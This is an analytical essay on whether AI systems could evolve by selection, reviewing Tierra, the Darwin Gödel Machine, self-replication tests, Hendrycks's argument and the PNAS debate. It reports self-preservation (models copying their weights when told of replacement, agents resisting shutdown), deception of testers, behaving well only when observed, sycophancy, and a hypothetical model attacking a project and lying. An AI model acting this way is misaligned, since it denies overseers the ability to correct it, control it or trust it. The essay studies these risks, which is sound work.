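Hintze also had a small but real language model teach a successor from scratch. After about two days on a rented data-centre chip, the successor reached around a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests. He estimates that making 100 better copies, each with about two thirds of the parent's knowledge, would take one consumer graphics card four and a half years.

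So the models that could evolve with little compute were weak, and capable ones needed too much compute to breed in this way. Hintze didn't test the obvious middle course, in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy on data that it has inherited and altered. This is a large gap, since that method would take far less compute than training from scratch and is close to how developers already make new versions.

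### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known example of open-ended evolution in a computer is Tierra, a simulated world that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, long before language models. Its inhabitants were short programs that copied themselves. Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992) describes Tierra's memory as a block of 60,000 instructions, in which the programs competed for space and computer time.

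Ray started with one ancestor program that could only copy itself. The system occasionally flipped a random bit, which changed an instruction, and some of the altered programs then made further errors when copying themselves. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed old and faulty programs. Ray didn't give the programs a task or score them, so a program was fit if it left copies before the reaper removed it.

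Parasites soon appeared. These were shorter programs that, according to Ars Electronica, had lost much of the code and couldn't replicate alone. They used their neighbours' copying code and were quick to copy because they were short. Hosts then evolved immunity, and later parasites evolved ways around it. Ray (1995) also lists hyper-parasites, which exploited the parasites, as well as cooperation and cheating, all of which evolved from the one ancestor.

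Tierra shows that blind selection works on software and can produce exploitation that nobody programmed. But Ray designed the world to make this possible. His programs were tiny, did nothing but copy themselves, and had a reasonable chance of still running after a random change. They also existed only inside a simulated computer with its own machine language, so they could not spread to real computers.

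The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles Tierra less than its name suggests. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such a proof is impossible to obtain in practice, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a test. They started with one coding agent, a language model with a simple harness. The agent read the records of its own failures, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its own code. This produced a new agent, which was then given the same kind of coding tests.

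The system archived each new agent that could still edit code. It chose parents from the whole archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few offspring, but every agent had some chance of being chosen. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

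Keeping the weaker agents helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues built only on the latest working version, or didn't let the part of the system that made the changes improve, the agents made less progress.

Only the harness evolved while the underlying language model stayed the same. The improvements also held with a newer version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. With that version, the original harness solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

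Müller and colleagues think that such systems are gradually becoming an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, and so decided what counted as success. He borrows a comparison from Claude, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine is like a corn breeder and Tierra is like a dish of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic. I think he is right about the Darwin Gödel Machine. People also fixed the rule for choosing parents, and an agent could have descendants only if that rule selected it.

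People have less of this control in later systems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how promising all its descendants are. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. This shifts the planning of variation from people to software. Such a system would still be domesticated if people kept control of the tests and the off switch, but its development would be much less like dog breeding.

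### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Feral AI would have to copy itself without a person's help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica on other machines, including the weights, code and software environment it needs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates the capability to self-replicate from the propensity to try, because a system might be able to do it but never try, or might try and fail. Most of the evidence is about capability.

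In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested agents built on two downloadable models. They told each agent to replicate itself and counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The agent using Meta's model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the one using Alibaba's in 9 of 10. Neither agent refused. In one failed attempt, an agent shut down the program that was running its own model.

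The title overstates the result, because the researchers told the systems to copy themselves, supplied the hardware and left the necessary files within reach. They also chose downloadable models, because an agent that reaches its model over the internet can copy only its harness, and if the provider turns off the server, the original and the copy both stop. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), 11 of 32 systems replicated, the best of them in 70% of trials. Systems with more capable models generally did better.

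The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 benchmark, *RepliBench*, tests the abilities an AI would need to replicate on its own: obtaining its weights, acquiring money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and staying there without people regaining control. Given ten attempts at a task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 of the 20 when tested on the hardest versions. Every model failed the kind of identity check that banks use. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

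The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has newer figures for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. These models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The Institute thought they would probably fail in real conditions, since its tasks were simplified and often used simulated services. It had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

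Results from May 2026 are more worrying because they cover the whole sequence. The website Live in the Future reports that, in tests by the research group Palisade, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a remote computer and set up a working AI model there in 81% of attempts, up from about 6% for Anthropic's flagship model of a year earlier. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, however, so the installed model may not have been another Claude. If it wasn't, the weights did not reproduce, although the harness and the instruction to replicate may have.

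There is also some evidence on whether models tend to copy themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites experiments from 2024 in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to other servers after being told that they would be replaced. These models were responding to a particular provocation, so the results are consistent with those of the Institute, which did not find spontaneous attempts.

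A review from October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, compares RepliBench with the 2025 study of 32 systems and calls the evidence conflicting. Neither study shows an AI replicating for a sustained period, without human help, against realistic obstacles. The May result makes the first step look much easier than it did when those studies came out, but a copy that is running at the end of a test may not be running a month later.

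### Who supplies the chips and the power?

All these tests took place on computers that people had built and connected to an electricity supply. Hintze thinks the secret spread of a large model would be easy to detect with current technology because the model needs so much computing power and electricity. An AI that stole computing power might avoid paying for it for a while, but it would still need somebody to repair the cooling system and eventually replace the chips. None of the evaluations tested whether an AI could build or run a power station or a chip factory.

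This dependence doesn't rule out evolution. Hintze points out that no organism supplies everything it needs. Viruses use the machinery of the cells they infect, and humans need a mate and must get some amino acids from food. An AI lineage could evolve while people maintained its surroundings, as Tierra's programs did.

An AI's dependence on computers gives people a way to intervene. Unlike a cell infected by a virus, the owner of a data centre can decide to turn off the machinery being used. The owner has to know which machines the AI is using and be willing to lose whatever else they run. The decision would be much harder if a hospital shared those machines.

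AI systems already compete for chips in one sense, since a chip running one model isn't available to another. Programs in Tierra gained space by copying themselves into it, but in a data centre people usually allocate the chips, based on what customers will pay for and what managers want to build. Feral AI would have to take chips without those people's agreement.

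## Would selection turn AI systems against human interests?

Biologists call a trait selfish if it spreads its bearer at the expense of others, whether or not the bearer has any motive. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has to get from an ant into a grazing animal. The fluke makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow may eat it. This trait spread without any hostility towards ants, because flukes that had it left more offspring than flukes that didn't.

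Hendrycks expects selection to give AI systems traits that work against human interests. AI plausibly meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but dogs and bus timetables also meet them without threatening people, so his argument needs several further premises.

### Hendrycks's argument

1. Companies and armies compete, and those that hand more decisions to AI gain an advantage over those that don't.
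2. They use many different AI systems, adapted to different purposes and bound by rules of different strictness.
3. Developers copy and imitate the systems that do best, so the traits of those systems become more common.
4. Some traits that help an AI do well or stay in use are harmful, such as deceiving people, gathering power and being hard to switch off.
5. The processes that lead animals to help one another would not lead AI systems to help people.
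6. Competition weakens the safety measures that might otherwise keep harmful traits out.
7. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish, and if they are also far more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will do better whenever it could profit from a crime that nobody would notice, even if it rarely commits one. A firm is also more likely to shut down an AI that is easy to turn off than one that has become part of its daily operations. An AI can even stay in use by only appearing useful. Developers train models partly on human ratings, so a model can score well by repeating the raters' mistaken beliefs.

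Competition also makes people accept risks they can see. Hendrycks imagines commanders who think there is a 10% chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons, but who are certain to lose the war if only the enemy has them. They may well take the chance. He also points out that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect, while modern systems teach themselves and researchers talk of "steering" them. This history shows that developers have given up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will become selfish, because an AI that nobody understands may still be docile.

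Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, even without any intent. The same would apply to a combine harvester that replaces farm workers. This broad definition makes the fourth premise easy to satisfy, but people would lose control of their future only if AI had more specific traits, such as resisting correction.

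### Why kinship and favours might not protect people

Animals often help one another at a cost to themselves. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for this behaviour and argues that they give no reason to expect evolved AI to help people.

One explanation is kinship. Natural selection can favour helping a relative when

*r* > *c* / *b*

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the relative gains, both measured in offspring. For full siblings *r* is one half, so a gene for helping a sibling can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion survives the correction. A person and an AI share no genes, so *r* is about zero and no benefit is large enough. AI systems would have far more in common with each other, and kin selection might make them favour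 their own kind. He adds that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and would not like AI to treat them as they treat cows.

Another explanation is reciprocity, in which an animal helps because it can expect a favour in return, or because a good reputation will bring it help from others. Reciprocity would protect people only while they had something to offer. Hendrycks remarks that people cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens. Butler similarly hoped that machines would be kind because they needed people, but that kindness would last only as long as the need did.

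Selection between groups would do little to protect humans either. A group whose members make sacrifices for each other can beat a group whose members don't, but once people contributed nothing, a group made up only of AI systems would beat a mixed one. Group selection also tends to make animals kind to insiders and brutal to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to other troops.

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right. Hendrycks says this would make people safe only if there are moral truths that reasoning can discover, those truths are good for humans, and the AI acts on them as well as knowing them. An AI that became convinced it should maximise pleasure might decide that humans take up too much space and energy, and replace them with happier digital minds.

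These are good reasons not to expect AI to become kind to people by itself. But sheepdogs obey shepherds, who are not their kin, because shepherds bred from the dogs that obeyed. The fifth premise leaves out this route to helpfulness, although Hendrycks relies on something like it when he proposes remedies.

### His remedies

Hendrycks doesn't think any one safeguard would be enough, so he wants several with different weaknesses. The first is to give AI better objectives. An AI could simulate a "moral parliament" instead of following one moral theory. If people thought utilitarianism had a 40% chance of being right and two rival theories had 30% each, the theories would get delegates in those proportions, and the AI would do whatever the delegates agreed on after bargaining.

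Objectives reward whatever passes the test. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that cut its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road. Hendrycks would therefore add checks inside the AI, including an "artificial conscience" (a separate module that blocks immoral actions) and tools that let people or other AI systems inspect its workings. He doubts that making an AI honest would be enough, because it might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe, much as 94% of academics in one survey rated themselves in the top half of their field.

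Well-behaved AI systems could still produce a bad result together, as fishermen can empty a sea that none of them wants emptied. Hendrycks proposes regulation and an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that would restrain any member that tried to seize power. Early human groups may have restrained would-be tyrants this way. The coalition would be useless if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if its members colluded against people.

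If these remedies can work at all, people can influence which traits spread. Whether selfish traits stay rare would then depend on how much control people have.

### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich think that people currently have a great deal of control over how AI systems are selected. They point out that people bred many kinds of dogs to be meek and obedient, and often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Although this selection was ruthless, it produced the opposite of selfishness.

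They accuse Hendrycks of changing what he means by natural selection partway through. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which includes breeding, to argue that AI will undergo natural selection. But his examples of it producing selfish creatures are parasitic flukes, cuckoos, and lions that kill their rivals' cubs. These animals are products of blind selection, in which nobody chooses which ones reproduce, so they are weak evidence about AI that people breed.

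This is a serious objection to Hendrycks's version of the argument. He could repair it by showing that competition leaves companies so little choice that their decisions have much the same effect as blind selection. Boudry and Friederich doubt this, because other dangerous technologies have become safer in competitive markets. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures that helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became much safer, although some early critics predicted that competition would erode its standards.

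The comparison with aviation is less reassuring than it looks. Passengers have a strong reason to choose a safe airline because they could die in a crash, but a company whose AI quietly breaks the law may profit while strangers are harmed. Boudry and Friederich say that safety depends on regulation and liability laws as well as on consumers. But they admit that AI is harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft, because it has so many uses and its makers don't fully understand how it works.

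They also don't claim that domesticated AI would be safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill, in which case the harm would come from what the breeders wanted.

An intelligent AI might also work out which traits its developers are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This reply seems too hasty, because selection never explains how a trait first appears, only why it spreads. Hendrycks's argument requires only that a few deceptive systems arise for some other reason and then pass the tests that eliminate openly selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich's stronger argument is that, for selfishness to build up in this way, it would have to increase over many generations without developers ever noticing and selecting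 against it.

They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if the systems went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time over many generations. They borrow an image from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight inside a walled jungle for control of a factory, and the winners use it to make more of themselves. A rogue group could set up such a contest deliberately, or someone could start one by mistake.

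Even then, Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would last, since a superintelligent AI would prefer to design its own successors. This is a fair point about evolution, but it isn't very reassuring, because an AI that designed its successors for its own purposes would have replaced humans in choosing which traits AI systems have.

### An experiment with a market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) tests what happens when people set the rules of a market and leave it to run. The researchers gave populations of 20 AI agents a series of sums with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the same Claude model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

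In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt Claude wrote by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents didn't know the payment rules, had no memory and never learned how they had done, so none of them could plan to exploit the market.

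After 25 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the first market. In the second, the agents were writing about half as much as before, and their accuracy had fallen to 10%. Working through a sum takes tokens, so penalising long answers also penalised correct ones. In eight of the ten runs of this market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy didn't fall, so the rewriting alone can't explain the drop.

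These results partly support both sides of the debate. Humans set the prices, so this was domestication. They got accurate agents when they charged for mistakes, but when they charged for something else, they bred a fault that nobody had asked for. Real customers would soon stop paying for wrong sums, but they would react more slowly to a fault that they couldn't see or that hurt somebody else. The experiment also provides little evidence about domination, because the agents became terse and inaccurate without becoming more hostile.

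### The exchange in PNAS

Szathmáry, one of the two biologists behind the "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, is known for his work on major transitions in evolution. In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading scientific journal. They objected to several of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. Boudry answered in his essay on the sorcerer's apprentice, then sent the journal a shorter version as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. The journal published it that summer with a reply from the three authors, dated 2 July.

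The first dispute is over whether people are still breeding AI when anyone can copy and modify a model. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, and argues that having many breeders makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type, because they want different things. Dog breeding, for example, produced many kinds of dog. This argument works for traits that only some breeders want. But different goals among breeders wouldn't stop the spread of a trait that helped an AI in almost any job, and Hendrycks thinks being hard to switch off is such a trait.

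Müller and colleagues also argue that a company's choices are only the first stage of selection. A firm may select for docility, but platforms may then favour versions that hold people's attention, and attackers will favour ones that are good at attacking. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, but says the harm would come from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive. He is right about where the blame lies, which matters for policy because governments can prosecute attackers and regulate platforms. But the distinction would matter less to the victims, and it would stop mattering to everyone else if an attacker released an AI that could go on copying itself after the attacker had lost interest.

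Their most important objection is that AI developers breed for intelligence, which lets people control other species. Farmers, by contrast, bred for traits that didn't affect their ability to control the animals, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry replies that people have spent decades making chess programs cleverer, and the programs now far outplay any grandmaster without having become harder to control.

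The chess example shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate. But a chess program has no information about the people who run it, and couldn't act against them if it did. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect companies to build AI systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful. A system like that might be able to escape human control whether or not it wanted to. The objection is largely about this ability, which the chess example doesn't address. On the other hand, Müller and colleagues underrate what breeders have achieved. People bred dogs for obedience as well as for their coats, and they can try to select for obedience in AI too.

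Müller and colleagues say that models already deceive people, and that some keep hidden triggers for bad behaviour despite ordinary safety training, so selectors can't tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks most apparent deception is a kind of storytelling. Models learn from human writing, so if researchers put one in a story about a rogue AI, it continues the story. He adds that companies train against deceptive behaviour when they find it, which should make it rarer.

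Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that real deception has to serve the deceiver's interests. Misleading wings help a moth leave more offspring, but a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

A model's future often depends on what people believe about it, because developers test a model before deciding whether to release it, retrain it or build on it. A model that wrongly appeared safe would be more likely to survive those decisions, even if it had no interest in surviving. Companies can also train a model only against the deception they detect. Hendrycks compares this with human societies, which have punished cheats for thousands of generations without getting rid of them, because some people cheat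 only when they can get away with it.

Testing may miss dangerous failures because they are very rare, as well as because AI systems deceive their testers. Müller and colleagues say that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and may never see the case in which it fails catastrophically. Boudry responds that dog breeders faced the same limits. But a hidden fault that a dog breeder misses usually affects only one litter, whereas a company can run the same faulty model in a million places on the day it is released.

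Boudry and Müller and colleagues also disagree about how urgent the problem is. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where COVID-19 was first reported. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage with a long history of selection in wild animals, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues reply that their comparison was about regulation, since scientists knew how such viruses reach people and governments could have regulated those routes. They cite tests in which AI agents copied themselves onto other machines, and say that this opens the way to uncontrolled evolution. Self-copying does remove one obstacle, but none of the copies in those tests had to survive for long against people trying to delete them.

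Müller and colleagues want governments to act before the evidence is conclusive because the worst outcome is so bad. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration set out for environmental threats. Boudry points out that caution can also lead to deaths, as when fear of nuclear power kept countries burning coal. He allows that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might be different. He also supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves, so the two sides are closer on policy than their argument suggests.

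Such a ban would need a way to tell when a system had become able to evolve. In another letter to the journal, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check for five things:

- Can the system create copies of itself without help?
- Do its prompts, memories or code carry over to later versions?
- Does anything change them along the way?
- Do rewards, markets or attempts at removal favour some versions over others?
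- Can the system reach cloud computers, robots or other outside resources?

Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry and forbid AI systems from obtaining cloud computers on their own. These rules would be more useful than arguing over whether selection across the whole AI industry is more like breeding or natural selection, since one system could be safely domesticated while another was close to going feral.

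### Selection for usefulness

The systems scientist Francis Heylighen thinks selection will make AI too eager to please. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) notes that living things must constantly rebuild and repair themselves or die, so natural selection has given them drives to find food, avoid danger and compete with rivals. Like Zador and LeCun, he says AI has no such history. If a language model's electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to get the power back.

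People choose AI because it is useful to them, and training rewards answers they like. Heylighen concludes that this makes AI submissive or sycophantic, meaning it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. He worries less about machines enslaving humanity than about chatbots encouraging paranoid or suicidal thinking, which has already happened.

This describes many chatbots well, but Hendrycks predicted sycophancy too, from the same cause, as a way for an AI to seem more useful than it was. The two accounts are compatible. An AI that flatters people makes them worse at judging it, even though it isn't seeking power over them. Domestication depends on that judgement, and an AI, unlike a dog, can talk people into believing that it has behaved well.

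Usefulness also depends on the user, and what an army or a fraudster finds useful may be very bad for everyone else. Heylighen cites Boudry and Friederich for his claim that nothing in the selection of AI would produce a desire for power, so on that point he is mostly repeating their argument.

### A hypothetical attack

Even a striking case of bad behaviour might not settle the dispute. Suppose, during a safety test, a model attacked a stranger's software project and lied to the person who ran it, but newer models from the same company did this less often.

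The first model would have deceived someone and acted at a stranger's expense, as Hendrycks fears. But this alone wouldn't show that selection had produced the behaviour. That would require evidence that models with the trait had spread because of it, and a decline in the trait among newer models would be evidence against this.

A decline in bad behaviour on tests could mean that a developer had found a bad trait and bred it out, as in domestication, or that newer models were better at recognising tests and behaved well when they did. In the second case, the developer would have selected for good behaviour under observation, much as emissions tests did with Volkswagen's cars. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how newer models behave when they believe nobody is testing them. That is hard to study because any attempt is itself a test, which the models might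 recognise.

### The same worry without evolution

Such behaviour could also arise without selection. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, an intelligent AI would tend to do things like keep itself running and acquire money and computing power, because these steps are useful for almost any goal. Boudry quotes Stuart Russell's summary: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry and Friederich trace the idea to work by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014, among others, and leave it aside because it is a separate argument.

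In Hendrycks's account, an AI resists shutdown because earlier systems that were hard to shut down left more successors. A second explanation is that the AI has a task and has worked out that it can't finish the task once it is off. This could happen in the first AI of its kind, with no ancestors, rivals or copies. A model that attacked a software project to finish its assignment would fit the second explanation better.

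Boudry finds instrumental convergence unconvincing. He argues that people use the word "goal" for two different things. An animal's goals are permanent drives tied to its own survival, while a program's are narrow targets that people give it. A chatbot does nothing until someone prompts it. Heylighen adds that the real world has far too many possible outcomes for any machine to calculate the best route to a goal, so the perfect goal-seeker that the theory assumes can't exist.

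Both points count against the idea that every intelligent machine must want to rule the world, but they are weaker against a more modest version of the theory. Unlike a system that waits for questions, an AI agent in the middle of a long task can have a reason to avoid interruption until it finishes. It also doesn't need to calculate every outcome to recognize that some resources are useful, just as most people know that money is useful without doing so.

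The two theories also imply different precautions. A ban on self-copying would help prevent feral evolution, but it would not stop a single AI from blocking its own shutdown so that it could finish its work.

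## When would AI that helps people survive selection?

Hendrycks allows that evolved AI might help people while they have something to offer in return, and Butler hoped that machines would be kind because they needed people. Lo and Zhao turn this idea into a mathematical model of when AI that helps people would outgrow AI that doesn't. The AI systems in the model have no motives, so they can't be kind. The helpful ones outgrow the rest only if the systems depend on people and people give more support to those that help them.

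### Helping or copying

In the model, an AI instance is the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a standard AI system. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, an instance either puts everything it earns into making more instances or diverts a fraction *c* to a service to people, such as public health. If *c* is 0.10 and a purely self-copying instance leaves 1.5 successors, a helpful one leaves 1.35. Lineages differ in their helpful share, *f*, the fraction of their instances that help, and they pass it on to later generations.

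In each generation, a shock hits every instance at once with probability *p*, such as a fault in the shared weights or a power failure. An instance then leaves successors only if people restore it or its lineage can repair itself. People restore each helpful instance with probability *s* and each self-copying one with probability 1 − *s*, so at *s* = 0.95 they restore 95% of the helpful instances and 5% of the others. Lo and Zhao write *hH* for the number of successors an instance gets when people restore it, and *hA* for the number it gets from its own lineage's repairs.

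Suppose one lineage maintains the electricity grid and a rival does nothing for people. The better grid lets people build more data centres, but both lineages can run in them, so the rival benefits equally without doing any of the work. If helping reduces the first lineage's reproduction by 10% per generation, its size relative to its rival falls by more than 99% in 50 generations. In the model this happens whenever people restore both kinds of instance equally often (*s* = 0.5), however valuable the help is and however much AI as a whole depends on people. Butler overlooked that although his machines all needed people, this gave no machine an advantage over the others for looking after them.

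The simplest solution is to pay for help. Suppose people also give instances a reward worth a fraction *B* of normal earnings, and aim it as accurately as they aim their repairs. Selection then favours lineages that always help if

*r* × *B* ≥ *c*, where *r* = 2*s* − 1

Here *r* is how much more likely people are to support a helpful instance than a self-copying one. The condition closely resembles the rule for kinship, except that accurate targeting takes the place of relatedness. If people never make mistakes, a 10% reward makes up for a 10% loss from helping. A reward half that size still does some good, because it halves the loss.

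Customers already pay for useful AI, which is one reason to think domestication can work, at least where what pleases the buyer is also good for everyone else. It is harder to know whether AI would help people when nobody pays it enough to cover the cost.

### Help as insurance

Without rewards, helping can still benefit a lineage as insurance against shocks. Suppose *p* = 0.02 (one shock every 50 generations on average), *c* = 0.10, people target perfectly, and lineages can't repair themselves. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. A lineage that always helps survives the shock intact, but helping reduces its growth factor by 10% in each of the 49 normal generations before the shock, leaving it at 0.6% of the size it could have reached.

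A lineage in which a fifth of the instances help gives up 2% of its growth in each normal generation. After 49 such generations, it is 37% of the size it could have reached. The shock then destroys four fifths of its instances, leaving it at 7.4% of that size, about 13 times as large as the lineage that always helped. Lineages in which 10% or 30% of the instances help end up slightly smaller, at 6.1% and 6.7%.

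Lo and Zhao show that, without rewards, the helpful share with the fastest long-run growth is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*hA*/*hH*)/*r*

If the formula gives less than 0, the best share is 0, and if it gives more than 1, the best share is 1. The formula applies when people target better than chance, so that *r* is above zero.

The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are more frequent and falls when helping takes more resources. The second is leakage, which occurs when people mistakenly restore self-copying instances that haven't helped them. The third is the effect of self-repair, since a lineage that can restore its own instances needs people less. Poor targeting makes *r* smaller, which increases both of these deductions.

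The table works out the formula for *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10.

| Targeting accuracy *s* | Self-repair relative to human repair (*hA*/*hH*) | Insurance value | Lost to leakage | Lost to self-repair | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.146 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.054 | 0.109 | 0.037 |
| 1.00 | 0.204 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
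| 0.855 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |

Even in the best case, selection favours only a little help. A fifth of the instances each spend a tenth of their earnings on people. This comes to 2% of the lineage's earnings, the same as the chance of a shock. A lineage gains nothing by helping once it can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, even if people's targeting is perfect. Nobody has measured how well AI systems can restore themselves. In self-replication tests, some systems installed working copies of themselves on other machines, but people had supplied the machines.

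The insurance works only if instances in the same lineage behave differently, so that some have helped when the shock comes. That is a large assumption about copies with identical weights, although different tasks and instructions could make them act differently. Lo and Zhao also work out the opposite extreme, in which all of a lineage's instances do the same thing in each generation. Selection then favours either always helping or never helping. With the table's values of *p* and *c*, it favours helping only if people target with at least 99.4% accuracy, even for a lineage with no self-repair.

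### How much help would people need?

AI might keep helping people but not enough for them to survive. Lo and Zhao use a simple equation for the growth of the human population. With the symbols changed, it is

growth = *g* + *E* × [*f* × *a* − (1 − *f*) × *d*]

where *g* is how fast the population would grow without AI, *a* is the good that helpful AI does and *d* is the damage that self-copying AI does. *E* is people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to them. To avoid decline, growth must be at least zero. Dividing by *E* and collecting the terms in *f* gives

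*f* ≥ (*d* − *g*/*E*) / (*a* + *d*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* = 0.1 per human generation, *a* = *d* = 0.2, and *E* approaches 1 as AI comes to vastly outnumber people. At an exposure of 0.5, people need no help, because their own growth makes up for the damage. At an exposure of 1, they need a helpful share of 0.25. Selection favours a share of only 0.20 in the best case, so the population would shrink by about 2% per generation. With the table's second and third rows, it would shrink by about 4% and 8%.

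If helpful AI did three times as much good, people would need a share of only 0.125, and the second row would be enough for them to grow. The result also depends on Lo and Zhao's assumption that self-copying AI harms people, though they don't model how. An AI that copied itself in some remote place without taking anything people needed would do no harm, and people would then need no help from it. Lo and Zhao also assume that the human population would grow without AI, although birth rates in much of the world are already too low for that.

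A shrinking human population doesn't necessarily die out. In the table's first two rows, AI can't repair itself, so the fewer people there are, the more damage each shock does to AI. The AI population eventually collapses and the human population recovers. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, AI that depends entirely on human repair can't drive the human population to zero. Butler was therefore partly right that AI's dependence on people protects them, but it does so because AI fails without them, and several generations could suffer before the recovery.

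If AI can repair itself well enough to outgrow people without their help, nothing stops the decline. The outcome may then depend on luck. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical settings and starting points, people's ability to restore AI grew with their numbers. Within ten human generations, people had secured enough help to keep growing in 52% of the runs. In Lo and Zhao's example of people succeeding, AI suffered five shocks in the first human generation, while in their example of people dying out it suffered one. The extra shocks held AI back while the human population grew.

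The equation measures how many people there are, not how much power they have. A large and growing population could still have lost control of its affairs, so a helpful share that prevents replacement might not prevent disempowerment.

### How the advantage of helping can disappear

Growth in the AI population can end the advantage of helping people, even if technology stays the same. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work after each shock, every new instance leaves less for the others, so self-repair becomes relatively more important. In the table's third row, AI numbers would have to grow by only about a third before helping people no longer gave an advantage. Later shocks can restore the advantage for a while by reducing AI numbers. But if AI can keep growing without human repair, its numbers eventually stay too high for shocks to restore the advantage, and the loss is permanent.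 This applies to work such as replacing damaged chips, but much less to software patches, because one patch can repair every copy at once.

A lineage might also spend its earnings on better self-repair instead of on people. When *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.10, each unit of earnings spent on helping yields nine times *hH* in extra restoration. If spending that unit on self-repair yields more, selection favours spending all of it on self-repair. The best helpful share then drops straight from 0.146 to 0, though the population would take time to follow.

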